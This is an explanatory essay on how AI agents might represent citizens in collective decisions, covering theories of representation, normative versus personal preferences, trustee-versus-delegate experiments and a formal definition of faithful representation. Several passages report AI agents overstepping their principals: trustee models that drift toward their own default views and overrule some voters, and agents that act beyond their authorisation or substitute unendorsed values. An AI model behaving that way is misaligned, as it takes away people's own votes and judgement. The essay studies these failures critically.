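# How AI agents should represent citizens' normative preferences: definitions, evidence and institutions

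## What does it mean to represent someone in a collective decision?

Political representation means bringing people's opinions, interests and perspectives into a decision in which they take no direct part. A member of parliament does this for a constituency, and a union negotiator does it for a workforce. A large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to converse in ordinary language) can now attempt it too, by interviewing a person and then arguing, ranking options or voting in her place. In 2019 the physicist César Hidalgo had already proposed an "augmented democracy" in which every citizen would have a digital twin, a model that uses data about her to predict what she would say or choose. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, find similar proposals as early as 2005 and note that limited technology long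 prevented serious tests of them.

Most discussions of the concept start from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. Pitkin began with the meaning of the word. To represent, in her account, is to "make present again", so that someone who is absent is nevertheless there in some sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* takes this definition as its starting point. Pitkin later admitted that this core meaning contains a paradox and is too vague to be much help by itself. The useful part of her analysis is a set of four narrower views of representation, which lead to quite different judgements of the same representative.

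### Four views of representation

On the formalistic view, a person becomes a representative through an institutional arrangement that provides authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is the process that gives the representative her position, and accountability is the means by which the represented can make her answer for what she does with it. A member of parliament, for example, gets her seat at one election and can lose it at the next. The closest equivalent so far for an AI agent is Habermolt, a public website that Low, Duys and colleagues built and studied (*Habermolt*, 2026). A user creates an agent, which interviews her and keeps a written memory of her views. On a schedule she sets, the agent looks for open debates, joins those where it judges its memory of her sufficient, and submits an opinion and a ranking of proposed group statements. She can later edit or withdraw anything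 it submitted, and a weekly email shows her one of its recent actions for review. These features provide some authorisation and accountability. But the formalistic view contains no standard for how well a representative behaves, so an agent that its user had properly switched on, and could switch off, would count as her representative even if it got every one of her opinions wrong.

Descriptive representation means resemblance. A citizens' assembly represents a country in this sense to the extent that its members match the population in age, region, income and outlook. Researchers aim for the same resemblance with agents when they generate simulated citizens in census proportions. Failures of resemblance can be hard to see from any single agent. In one Habermolt debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same four words, although nearly all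 of those agents had a substantial memory to draw on. Each opinion might have passed as its user's, but the opinions were more alike than those of a group of people would be.

A monarch or a flag represents a nation symbolically, and succeeds if the people represented accept it as standing for them. By this test, Albania's AI "minister", Diella, could succeed as a symbol of clean government without deciding anything. El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* describes how Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the public procurement brief to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping citizens use a government website. Parliament ratified his cabinet in September 2025, and the avatar was shown on two large screens in traditional Albanian dress, with a promise of decisions free of favouritism. Nobody named a person who would be legally responsible for those decisions,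 and almost a year later the system's role in tenders was still unclear. When Rama presented a new procurement model, he said that technology would support each step while humans made the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* from the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency.

Substantive representation concerns what a representative does for people. A councillor who gets a bus route restored has represented its passengers, whether or not she resembles them. Anthis and colleagues measured something close to this with simulated people, whose agents negotiated over how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. The researchers scored each outcome by comparing the final budget with the one each person had wanted, subtracting half the sum of the differences from 100. If a person wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settled on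 25 each, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80. Across 5,947 negotiations, simulated people who told their agents to write longer messages or to cooperate less got budgets closer to the ones they wanted. How much an agent achieves for someone therefore depends partly on how she instructs it, which is a problem if everyone is supposed to count equally.

Pitkin never explained how the four views fit together, and a representative can satisfy one without satisfying another. A model that a company trains on someone's private messages without her knowledge might resemble her closely, even though she never authorised it to represent her. Pitkin thought that many quarrels about representatives come from applying the test for one view to another. The same mistake is easy to make with software. If a developer shows that an agent predicts people's votes well, that is evidence of resemblance,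 but not yet a reason for the agent to cast those votes.

Those who hold the substantive view have long disagreed over whether a representative should do what people want or what is good for them. Political theorists associate the first position with James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, who described representative government as a "delegation" to a few elected citizens and warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". A delegate, in this sense, does what the represented say or would say. Edmund Burke took the second position, telling the voters of Bristol in 1774 that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". His representative is a trustee, who does what he judges to be best for them. Pitkin held that both sides were partly right, and that a representative must serve people's interests while staying responsive to their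 wishes. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this choice to language models. In its simulations, models that voted as long-term trustees drifted towards their own default opinions on contested questions.

### The parts of a collective decision

Economists call the person who hands over a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. In AI, "agent" also has a technical meaning, which is a system that takes a general instruction, plans how to carry it out and acts on the plan without step-by-step supervision. An AI representative is an agent of this kind that takes part in a collective decision in place of its principal, who may be one person or a group. The principal–agent picture does not fit every kind of representation. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge points to legislators who speak for people outside their own districts, who can neither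 appoint them nor vote them out. Some AI systems are in a similar position.

A social choice function is a rule that takes people's preferences and gives an outcome, while a decision mechanism is the procedure people actually go through to decide. Suppose five neighbours have money to spend on either a park or a library, and three prefer the park. If the social choice function is "whatever most of them prefer", it gives the park. But if the mechanism is an evening show of hands and two of the park's supporters work nights, the library wins by two to one. Each absent neighbour could instead send a proxy to vote for the park, which is a simple case of Pitkin's "making present". The park would then win by three to two, and the mechanism would give the outcome that the social choice function prescribes.

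*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) states the same ideas in general terms. Each participant *i* has a type θᵢ, which captures her preferences over the possible outcomes. A social choice function is a mapping *h*: Θ → Ω, where Θ is the set of all possible combinations of types and Ω is the set of outcomes. A mechanism takes the current state of the discussion and what the participants say or do, and produces the next state, possibly with some randomness. The final state is the outcome. A mechanism implements *h* when the participants' behaviour under it leads to the outcome that *h* assigns to their preferences.

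In Jarrett and colleagues' working example, three to five people in the United Kingdom are asked a question, such as whether the country should adopt a universal basic income. Each writes an opinion without seeing the others'. A language model drafts a consensus statement, each person criticises the draft, and the model revises it. The revised statement is the outcome. An AI representative would write one participant's opinion and criticism for her. Jarrett and colleagues judge the representative by whether the group reaches a result equivalent to the one it would have reached had she written for herself. The representative's wording can differ from hers if the difference doesn't affect that result.

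However, the type θᵢ covers a neighbour's preferences over outcomes without separating what she wants for herself from her normative preferences, which are her views of how everyone should act or be treated. She may use the library every day and still think the money should go to the park, because the children nearby have nowhere to play. A representative that relies only on her reading habits will vote for the library.

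### Standing for people and modelling their norms

People use the word "represent" for AI systems in at least three situations, and it does not mean the same thing in all of them.

In the simplest case, an agent speaks for one person. The great practical advantage is that a real person can say whether the agent represented her accurately. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 746 Americans, each of whom tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, they gave their views to a single model that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single model. People did not rate the procedure as significantly fairer when they spoke for themselves than when an agent spoke for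 them.

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but these judgements explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". Apparently, an agent can represent a person's views accurately without giving her everything she values about taking part herself. The comparison is limited because participants who took part directly were arguing with four machines.

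People who are represented by a proxy may lose some of the chance to change their minds. In the same experiment, participants' own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent took part for them, a small but statistically significant difference. An agent presents the opinion its principal held when she was interviewed, which she might have changed had she joined the discussion herself. Some political theorists go further and argue that being represented helps to create people's preferences, so those preferences are not fully formed beforehand.

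Representation becomes harder when one system speaks for a whole population. Opinion polls have done this since the 1930s, using a statistical form of descriptive representation. They assume that a random sample can stand for everyone within a margin of error, which *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) calls the microcosm hypothesis. Newer tools rest on other assumptions. On the platform Polis, participants write statements and vote on one another's, and software looks for statements that otherwise dissimilar people endorse. Language models can condense thousands of free-text opinions into a page. These procedures can give different answers for the same population, and Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of all procedures to check the answers against. They therefore want such outputs to guide public debate and never to serve as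 binding decisions.

The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that someone can become a group's informal representative without authorisation from its members, just because an audience treats his words as the group's. A system can become a population's representative in the same way. If a city council reads a machine-written summary as what the residents want, for that council the summary represents the residents, including those who have never heard of it.

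In the third situation, the agent does not represent any citizen. Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, imagine an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. The retailer has told it to consider price, quality and reliability. A local official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Another supplier's salesperson writes emails that disparage a racial group or a political party. A third supplier, which has been delivering late, offers to file a false report about the retailer's competitor if the agent renews its contract. The retailer cannot write instructions for every such case, and with thousands of suppliers it cannot check each choice.

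The agent acts on behalf of the retailer. Hadfield and her co-authors say they do not imagine such agents as citizens with political views of their own. The agent needs to know what the surrounding community treats as wrong, which differs between communities. One community might want a supplier to lose the contract if its salesperson makes racial insults, but not if the salesperson criticises a political party. Another might hold that free speech makes both irrelevant to a purchase. In the essay, "normative competence" means the ability to predict such judgements and the penalties that follow, and to adjust to them.

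The examples so far use "represent" in two senses. In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, the political theorist Thomas Fossen distinguishes acting for others (*vertreten* in German), as elected officials do for their voters, from portraying something as something (*darstellen*), as a picture does. The agent that speaks for one person and the system that speaks for a population both claim to act for people, so we can ask who gave them the right. The purchasing agent only portrays a community, for example as one that keeps political pressure out of business. That portrayal can be wrong, but its maker doesn't need a mandate from the community. An agent that acts for someone usually needs a portrayal of her to work from, but the portrayal alone is not enough to represent her in a decision. A marketing firm's digital twin of a customer may predict her opinions very well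 without acting for her in any decision.

What an agent must do to represent people, and how anyone could check, differs across these cases. For the neighbour on the night shift, one could compare the proxy's vote with the vote she would have cast. But asking her every time defeats the purpose of having a proxy, and without asking, one can only predict her vote. For a city, there may be no single right answer to compare with, so it matters more who chose the procedure and whether the residents can challenge it. For the purchasing agent, one could look at what the community punishes, but people leave many wrongs unpunished, and the community may not yet have a settled view on the newest questions.

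## Which of a person's preferences should the agent carry, and may it overrule them?

Suppose the five neighbours next have to decide whether residents may park on the pavement of their narrow street. Three own cars and would benefit. But two of those three think nobody should park there, because wheelchairs and pushchairs could not get past, and the two neighbours without cars agree. Each neighbour sends an agent to vote. If the agents vote for what would suit their principals, parking wins by three to two. If they vote for the rule their principals think is right, parking loses by four to one. Either way, each agent votes on accurate information about its principal.

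Ruth, one of the two reluctant drivers, wants to park outside her own door, but her normative preference is that nobody, herself included, should park on the pavement. That preference rests on one of her values, that people who have trouble walking should still be able to get about. This value also bears on questions nobody has asked her yet, such as where the council should leave its bins. She also has interests, which are whatever would be good for her, whether or not she wants it. If her knees are failing, a clear pavement may soon do her more good than a parking space, even if she has never thought about it.

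### One ranking or several

Economists usually give each person a single ranking of the possible outcomes, as Jarrett and colleagues do with their type θᵢ. John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* gives each person two. A person's subjective preferences are the ones she actually has, whatever her reasons for them. Her ethical preferences are the ones she has when she thinks about society impersonally. Harsanyi identified these by asking what she would choose if she had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. Suppose each of the three drivers gains 1 point a day from pavement parking, and each of the other two people loses 3 points a day by having to walk in the road. With an equal chance of being any of the five, Ruth would expect to lose (2 × 3 − 3 × 1) / 5 = 0.6 points a day, so her ethical preference would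 be against parking.

Normative preferences include more than Harsanyi's ethical preferences. For example, a person may believe that nobody should work on a Sunday because God forbids it. Her view is about how everyone should act, but she did not reach it by imagining herself in other people's places.

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised economists for expecting a single ranking to describe a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces the passage, in which he wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Sen thought Harsanyi's two rankings were an advance, but they gave no basis for choosing when the two conflict, as another blog post, *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), explains. He proposed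 ranking the rankings themselves. Ruth, for example, might place the ranking that puts a clear pavement first above the one that puts her own convenience first, at least when she votes. An agent given both rankings, but not which one she places higher, would still have no basis for deciding how to vote.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguishes what people want for themselves as consumers from what they think, as citizens, society ought to do. *At the Monument to General Meade* (2000) recounts a seminar he taught near the Gettysburg battlefield, where he provoked the class by proposing that the government auction the site to the highest bidder. A student objected that the Park Service should honour what the soldiers did there. Sagoff replied that economists could include her view by measuring how much she would pay to see it prevail. She answered that she was describing what society ought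 to do, not her own well-being, and that no sum of money from her could add to the value of the place. In Sagoff's terms, she was speaking as a citizen, and measuring her willingness to pay would misinterpret her view as a consumer preference. He had defended a similar position in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981).

The philosopher Russell Keat accepted many of Sagoff's arguments but not this division of people into two roles. In *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994), he argued that the conflict is between values that a culture shares, some about protecting nature and others about pursuing consumption. His point matters for the one neighbour who favours pavement parking. Besides wanting a space, this neighbour may think that people who work long hours should be able to keep a car near home, which is as much a normative preference as Ruth's. An agent that treated this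 view as a mere wish for convenience would be taking a side in the dispute.

Normative preferences are hard for an agent to learn in practice because most of the available data concern wants. Purchases, clicks and parking habits record what people do for themselves, and a question such as "How would this rule affect you?" also draws answers about what they want for themselves. To find out Ruth's normative preference, the agent has to ask her what she thinks the rule should be for everyone. The agent should still report wants in other decisions. If the street has four parking permits to share out, for example, the neighbours need to know who needs a space.

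### Dworkin's objection to counting views about other people

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a preference personal if it is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and external if it concerns what other people should have. He argued that utilitarianism, which favours the policy that satisfies preferences most overall, can fail to treat people as equals when it counts external preferences, even if it gives everyone's preferences the same weight. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If their preferences count, each swimmer benefits from her admirers' preferences as well as her own, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. Similarly, people whom others despise get less because of what their neighbours think of them.

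Harsanyi agreed on this point, and in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* he excluded external preferences from the social utility function, the sum a utilitarian uses to compare policies. A person's ethical preferences may reflect her view of which policy has the highest sum, but they are not counted in it.

The pavement vote counts one vote per resident rather than adding up satisfactions, so nobody counts twice. A system that added wants and normative preferences together would bring back double counting. Suppose each resident gets one point for what would suit her and one for what she thinks right. The two neighbours without cars put both points against parking, the willing driver puts both in favour, and the two reluctant drivers split theirs. Parking loses by six to four, but Ruth's two points cancel out while the neighbours without cars each count twice. A designer who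 combined behavioural data and stated opinions in one score could produce this result without noticing.

However, giving everyone one vote does not remove Dworkin's worry about contempt. Suppose four of the five neighbours think nobody should hold Muslim prayers in the street's shared hall. This is also a view about a general rule, and it would also win by four to one. Dworkin did not expect voters or legislators to separate their external preferences from their personal ones. He argued that people need individual rights against the decisions that external preferences are likely to produce. For AI representatives, too, it seems better to limit what the group can decide than to have each agent censor the person it represents by dropping their external preferences. Ruth's agent, for example, would have to ignore her view of what her neighbours may do with their cars, and would then vote for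 parking.

### Preferences that people form while answering

So far, we have assumed that Ruth has a view about pavement parking before her agent asks for it. Psychologists have had reason to doubt such assumptions since 1971, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets. One bet offered a high chance of a small win, and the other a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher selling price on the riskier one. People with a settled ranking would have favoured the same bet both times. The usual explanation is that people construct a preference as they answer, and the form of the question influences it.

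Opinion polls face the same criticism. Revel and Pénigaud report that some sociologists consider public opinion an artefact, because pollsters demand answers to questions they have framed themselves. An interview with an AI agent might shape opinions more than a poll does, since it can last longer and adapt to each reply. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we cannot tell whether it respects them or leads them to want what it provides.

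People may also be poor judges of whether an agent has captured their view. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a researcher and participants together wrote descriptions of agents to represent the participants' preferences about home energy. The participants tended to accept the agents' views as their own, even where the agents expressed them quite differently. Participation "may drive overtrust", according to the paper's subtitle. This weakens the obvious safeguard of showing Ruth her agent's statement and asking whether it is right.

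None of this shows that interviewers can create whatever preferences they like. Ruth has walked past badly parked cars for years, so rewording the question probably won't change her view. People construct more of their answer when the question is unfamiliar, as many questions about AI policy are. People also form many of their best opinions by talking, so forming a view during a conversation doesn't make it false. The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, depends on this. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to argue in small groups, and survey them again. They treat the second answers as more informative than the first.

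An agent could at least ask the same question in several ways and check whether the answer stays the same. If it does not, the agent should report that Ruth has no settled view. Current models seem to be bad at recognising such cases. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish when a user's stated preferences determine an action from when they do not. An agent built on such a model may do things its user never authorised and present them as her preference. When a platform combines many people's incomplete preferences, the same failure can create a consensus that does not exist in the data.

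### Representing the reasons behind a preference

If preferences depend so much on how someone asks for them, a list of them may be the wrong thing to give an agent. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject the claim that an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of preferences, whether those of one principal or the combined preferences of many. They argue that people derive their preferences from values, and that some values are incommensurable, so a person may have no ranking of the options. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit the system's social role and are negotiated by the people affected. A lawyer, for example, pursues her client's aims but may not lie to the court for him, however strongly he prefers it. A voting agent's role might similarly require it to follow Ruth's view of the rule and to tell her when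 it is unsure.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, develop the criticism and propose "thick models of value", which record more about a value than its place in a ranking. They point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. A ranking also leaves out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings look like a difference in taste, although each group has arguments that the other could answer.

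Companies already describe values in plain text, for instance in the constitutions they use to train language models. Edelman and colleagues think this is not enough, because a text can mix values with slogans and leaves the language model to work out how they fit together. They say a thick model of values should separate values from signals such as fads and addictions, represent norms and commitments that people share, and apply the reasons behind a value to new situations.

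The last of these would help Ruth's agent. Suppose someone at the meeting proposes to allow parking wherever a metre and a half of pavement stays clear. Ruth has ranked a ban above free parking, but that ranking doesn't show what she would think of the new option. Her reason for opposing parking would be good evidence. She might accept the amendment if her concern is that wheelchairs could not get past, but probably would not if she thinks drivers already get too much of the street.

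Defenders of preferences reply that, in principle, preferences can be defined over outcomes described in enough detail to include the reasons for them. Edelman and colleagues object that this would take impractically large models. Economists have also proposed excluding choices that people make under addiction or on false information. Edelman and colleagues answer that someone must first decide what counts as addiction or full information, which a preference ranking cannot settle. But thick models face a similar problem. If they limit what can count as a value, their designers must choose the limits, and these may exclude something a citizen cares about. Harsanyi thought it a "morally unacceptable imposition" to make a competent adult live by other people's value judgements. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few existing implementations.

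### Correcting a mistake and replacing a judgement

An agent that votes for the amendment goes beyond what Ruth told it, but only by applying her own reason to a new option. Harsanyi's account of informed preferences would let the agent go further. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and prefers medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Medicine A would cure him, and B would do nothing. Ron's informed preferences are those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, so they favour A. Harsanyi defined a person's true interests in terms of their informed preferences, which keeps their own aims as the standard and corrects only their errors.

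Nobody can observe an informed preference, because it is hypothetical. Harsanyi suggested estimating it from what the person already prefers and from what knowledgeable people prefer. Ron's informed preference is easy to estimate, since nearly everyone wants the medicine that works. But Harsanyi also cites the dying Freud, who refused strong painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. Most well-informed patients would have chosen otherwise, so an estimate based on their preferences would have been wrong about Freud. Harsanyi also conceded that anyone estimating another person's informed preferences must rely on their own best information, which may contain errors. A language model's estimate would likewise depend on the information the model has, including any errors in it.

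Extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is what people would want if they knew more, were more rational and had more time to reflect. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) connects this idea with voting. Small investors rarely vote their shares even when a fund allows them to, so the paper proposes AI proxies trained on each investor's stated preferences. It suggests that better models could choose as investors would with more information or experience. Consider an investor who generally supports climate measures but makes an exception for the industry she works in. A proxy that follows her stated views will respect the exception, but one that extrapolates has to decide whether she would drop it if she were wiser, and her stated preferences don't provide the answer.

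The coding instructions in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI assistants can weaken people's control over their own decisions, suggest a workable test. Raters check whether the assistant acts on values the user has expressed or introduces one she has not endorsed. "Take the X job because it pays more" fails the test unless she has said that pay is her priority. By this test, Ruth's agent may tell her that the proposed ban would not cover her street, but it may not vote for parking on the ground that parking spaces raise house prices.

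*Positive Alignment* (2026) favours AI that supports human flourishing but leaves open when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. Harsanyi thought force is justified only to prevent "utterly intolerable damage" to the person or serious damage to innocent bystanders. He also thought people are generally free to withhold their help, so they need not buy an alcoholic another drink. An agent that casts Ruth's vote against her instructions does more than withhold help, because it uses her power for a purpose she rejects. Refusing to cast it is closer to refusing the drink, but she still loses her vote unless the agent warns her in time to cast it herself.

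### An experiment with trustees

Fulay and colleagues tried to measure what changes when a language model votes for people's long-term good instead of predicting their votes. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). They chose ten contested proposals, on subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. Each proposal had a reversed version, so that a "yes" to one meant a "no" to the other. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on behalf of each imaginary person.

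As a delegate, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined the six scores as

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and recorded a "yes" if its total was higher. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a low α gives little weight to the future. Take a policy that scores 30 in the first period, while people adjust to it, and 60 in each of the other five, against a steady 50 without it. With α = 1 the policy wins by 330 to 300. With α = 0.5 it loses by about 88 to 98.

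A simpler version used only two scores, U(α) = α·u(short) + (1 − α)·u(long). The meaning of α is reversed here, so a higher value gives the short term more weight. One biography describes Maria, a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, Claude scored a "yes" vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a "no" vote 75 and 50. The trustee therefore votes "yes" whenever the short term has less than half the weight. As a delegate, Claude predicted that Maria would vote "no".

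The researchers also asked each model for its own position on every proposal, with no biography. On the contested proposals, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards that default position:

| | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
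| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from an average of 59 per cent among delegates to 92 per cent among trustees. The defaults leaned liberal, so Republican profiles changed most. Such a trustee would overrule some citizens far more often than others. If many people used the same model, its maker would gain influence over all their votes.

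On the five proposals with an expert consensus, trustees generally moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100, and agreement with the experts among Republican profiles rose from 68 to 87 per cent. This is the main evidence for letting an agent use its judgement, but the models' defaults on these proposals almost always matched the experts' position already, so a trustee that simply drifted towards its default would have produced the same gain. Distinguishing judgement from drift would require proposals on which the model's default and the experts disagree.

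The smaller models were also inconsistent. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food 100 per cent of the time and, when the researchers reversed the wording, voted to ban it 97 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku's figures were 100 and 86 per cent. Some of the smaller models' movement may therefore come from a tendency to answer "yes".

The comparison also changes two things at once, the length of time the model considers and the kind of preference it represents, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Under the delegate prompts, the model predicts how the person would vote, which depends partly on her view of what the rule should be. Under the trustee prompts, it judges what would benefit her, whereas Burke's trustee was supposed to judge what was good for the whole nation. Another biography describes Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports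 her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it voted for the pension because she could use the money, and her view of what a government should provide played no part in its reasoning. The pavement vote went wrong in the same way when the agents counted who would gain from a parking space.

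Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that, because their voters were invented, they could not check whether the delegates predicted anyone's vote correctly or whether the trustees served anyone's interests. They covered only American issues and used models from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with real voters or current models.

### Newer evidence on informed views

Later work bears on a trustee that tries to vote as its principal would after learning more. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave balanced information to real and simulated people and compared how their opinions changed. It reports that the real people became less hostile to the opposing party, while those simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile. A model could therefore describe someone's present opinion well and still be wrong about which way it would move if she learned more.

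Letting simulated citizens discuss the question does not guarantee a better prediction. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated discussions with a real deliberative poll and found that looking like a deliberation, matching the population's opinions and changing position in response to other speakers are separate properties, so a simulation that has one may lack the others.

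Deliberative polls are an imperfect standard too. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses them to judge how language models influence their users' views, but it concedes that a model's influence might sometimes be better than the poll's, for example if the model supplies information that the poll's participants lacked. It recommends investigating large differences between the two case by case, with particular suspicion of any that benefit the company that made the model.

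A more direct approach is to let people choose how an agent should act for them, then compare its decisions with their own. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 296 people chose between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and decided whether the agent should work from those instructions or from their past choices. Their bonus could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had reason to take the task seriously. However, lotteries involve only a person's own money. To study normative preferences, researchers could offer voters a choice between an agent that repeats their current view of a general rule and one that predicts what they would think after hearing the arguments. They could then give the voters those arguments and see which agent had cast the vote each person now wanted.

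## How can faithful representation of one person be defined formally?

It is easy to check whether an agent cast the vote its principal wanted when the only options are "yes" and "no". This is harder to check when the agent writes a paragraph, because even the principal would word it differently each time. Jarrett and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent can take the principal's place without changing how good the outcome is expected to be for the participants. They first presented this definition at a machine-learning workshop in 2023.

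### Behaviours and payoffs

In their framework, each participant *i* has a behaviour πᵢ. For every state *x* of the discussion, which can include everything that has happened so far, πᵢ gives the probability of each thing the participant might say or do next. For example, Ruth might respond to a draft statement in favour of a pavement parking ban by agreeing with probability 0.9 and asking for an exception with probability 0.1. π without a subscript stands for the behaviours of all the participants together.

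The outcome function *f*(π, τ) gives the probability of each outcome ω when the mechanism τ runs to completion with people behaving as π describes. A payoff function *g*ᵢ(ω, θᵢ) measures how good ω is for a participant of type θᵢ. Jarrett and colleagues write π* for the participants' true behaviours and π̃ for the behaviours of the same group after an agent has replaced one or more members. They ask when π̃ is equivalent to π*.

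### Three tests of equivalence

The obvious test of faithful representation is whether, in every state, an agent says each thing with the same probability as its principal would. Jarrett and colleagues consider this too strict, because an agent could fail by writing "whilst" where Ruth writes "while". If we could separate the relevant part of what people say, such as content, from the irrelevant part, such as style, the agent would only have to match the relevant part. But there is seldom an obvious way to separate them.

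They also call the copying test too weak because small differences can build up. If an agent's opinion differs slightly from the person's, the draft changes slightly, and everyone then criticises a draft they would not otherwise have seen. This objection applies only to approximate copies, since an exact copy would pass all three tests.

A second test looks one step ahead. Let *Q*(*x*, *u*) be any function that gives a score to each participant for a state *x* and the things *u* that people say in it. The test compares

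(𝔹*Q*)(*x*, *u*) = E[*Q*(*x*′, *u*′)]

for the true behaviours and for the agent's. Here *x*′ is the state that the mechanism produces from *x* and *u*, *u*′ is what the participants say in reply, and E is the average over everything left to chance. The operation 𝔹 is a Bellman operator, a standard tool for working out the long-run value of actions. An agent passes if this average is the same for every mechanism in a chosen set 𝒯 and every scoring function in a chosen set 𝒬.

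The whole-episode test repeats the same operation from the end of the discussion back to its start. It requires a match only in the payoff each participant can expect from the final outcome.

Jarrett and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that any agent that passes the copying test also passes the one-step test, and any agent that passes the one-step test also passes the whole-episode test. This assumes that applying 𝔹 to a function in 𝒬 always gives another function in 𝒬. If 𝒯 contains every conceivable mechanism and 𝒬 every conceivable function, only an exact copy passes the one-step test. If some part of what people say can vary without ever affecting expected payoffs, some agents pass the whole-episode test but fail the other two.

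The proof of this last claim constructs such an agent. Suppose Ruth is sometimes blunt and sometimes polite, and her agent makes the same points but is always polite. The one-step test allows a *Q* that gives a point whenever the next message is blunt, so the agent fails. But if the mechanism ignores tone, everyone's expected payoff is the same with the agent as with Ruth, so the agent passes the whole-episode test. Jarrett and colleagues define representation by the whole-episode test.

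Whether a feature of style is irrelevant depends on the mechanism, and people can easily guess wrong. Anthis and colleagues ran simulated budget negotiations and found no significant difference between agents that argued from personal stories and agents that used structured logic. But agents had more influence when they wrote long messages or spoke late in the discussion. An agent that makes all of Ruth's points in half as many words might therefore fail to represent her in such a negotiation.

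### Measuring the difference

Real agents will rarely pass any of these tests exactly, so Jarrett and colleagues also define a measure of how far an agent falls short:

Representativity(π*, π̃) = max 𝓛( E*[*Q*(ω)], Ẽ[*Q*(ω)] ), over all τ in 𝒯 and *Q* in 𝒬

E*[*Q*(ω)] is the average payoff when everyone behaves as they really would, and Ẽ[*Q*(ω)] is the average payoff with the agent in place. Both are lists with one number per participant. 𝓛 measures the discrepancy between the lists, using the average difference, for example. The formula takes the largest discrepancy that any mechanism in 𝒯 and any payoff function in 𝒬 can produce. Representativity is therefore a measure of error, so lower values are better and zero is perfect.

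Suppose three neighbours, A, B and C, vote on whether to close their street to cars on Sundays. A and B vote "yes". C would vote "no", but her agent wrongly votes "yes". Give C a payoff of 1 if the street stays open and 0 if it closes, and let 𝓛 be the difference in her payoff. The result depends on the voting rule:

| Rule | Outcome with C's own vote | Outcome with the agent's vote | Difference in C's expected payoff |
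|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Street closes | Street closes | 0 |
| Draw one ballot at random | Closes with probability 2/3 | Street closes | 1/3 |
| Unanimity needed to close | Street stays open | Street closes | 1 |

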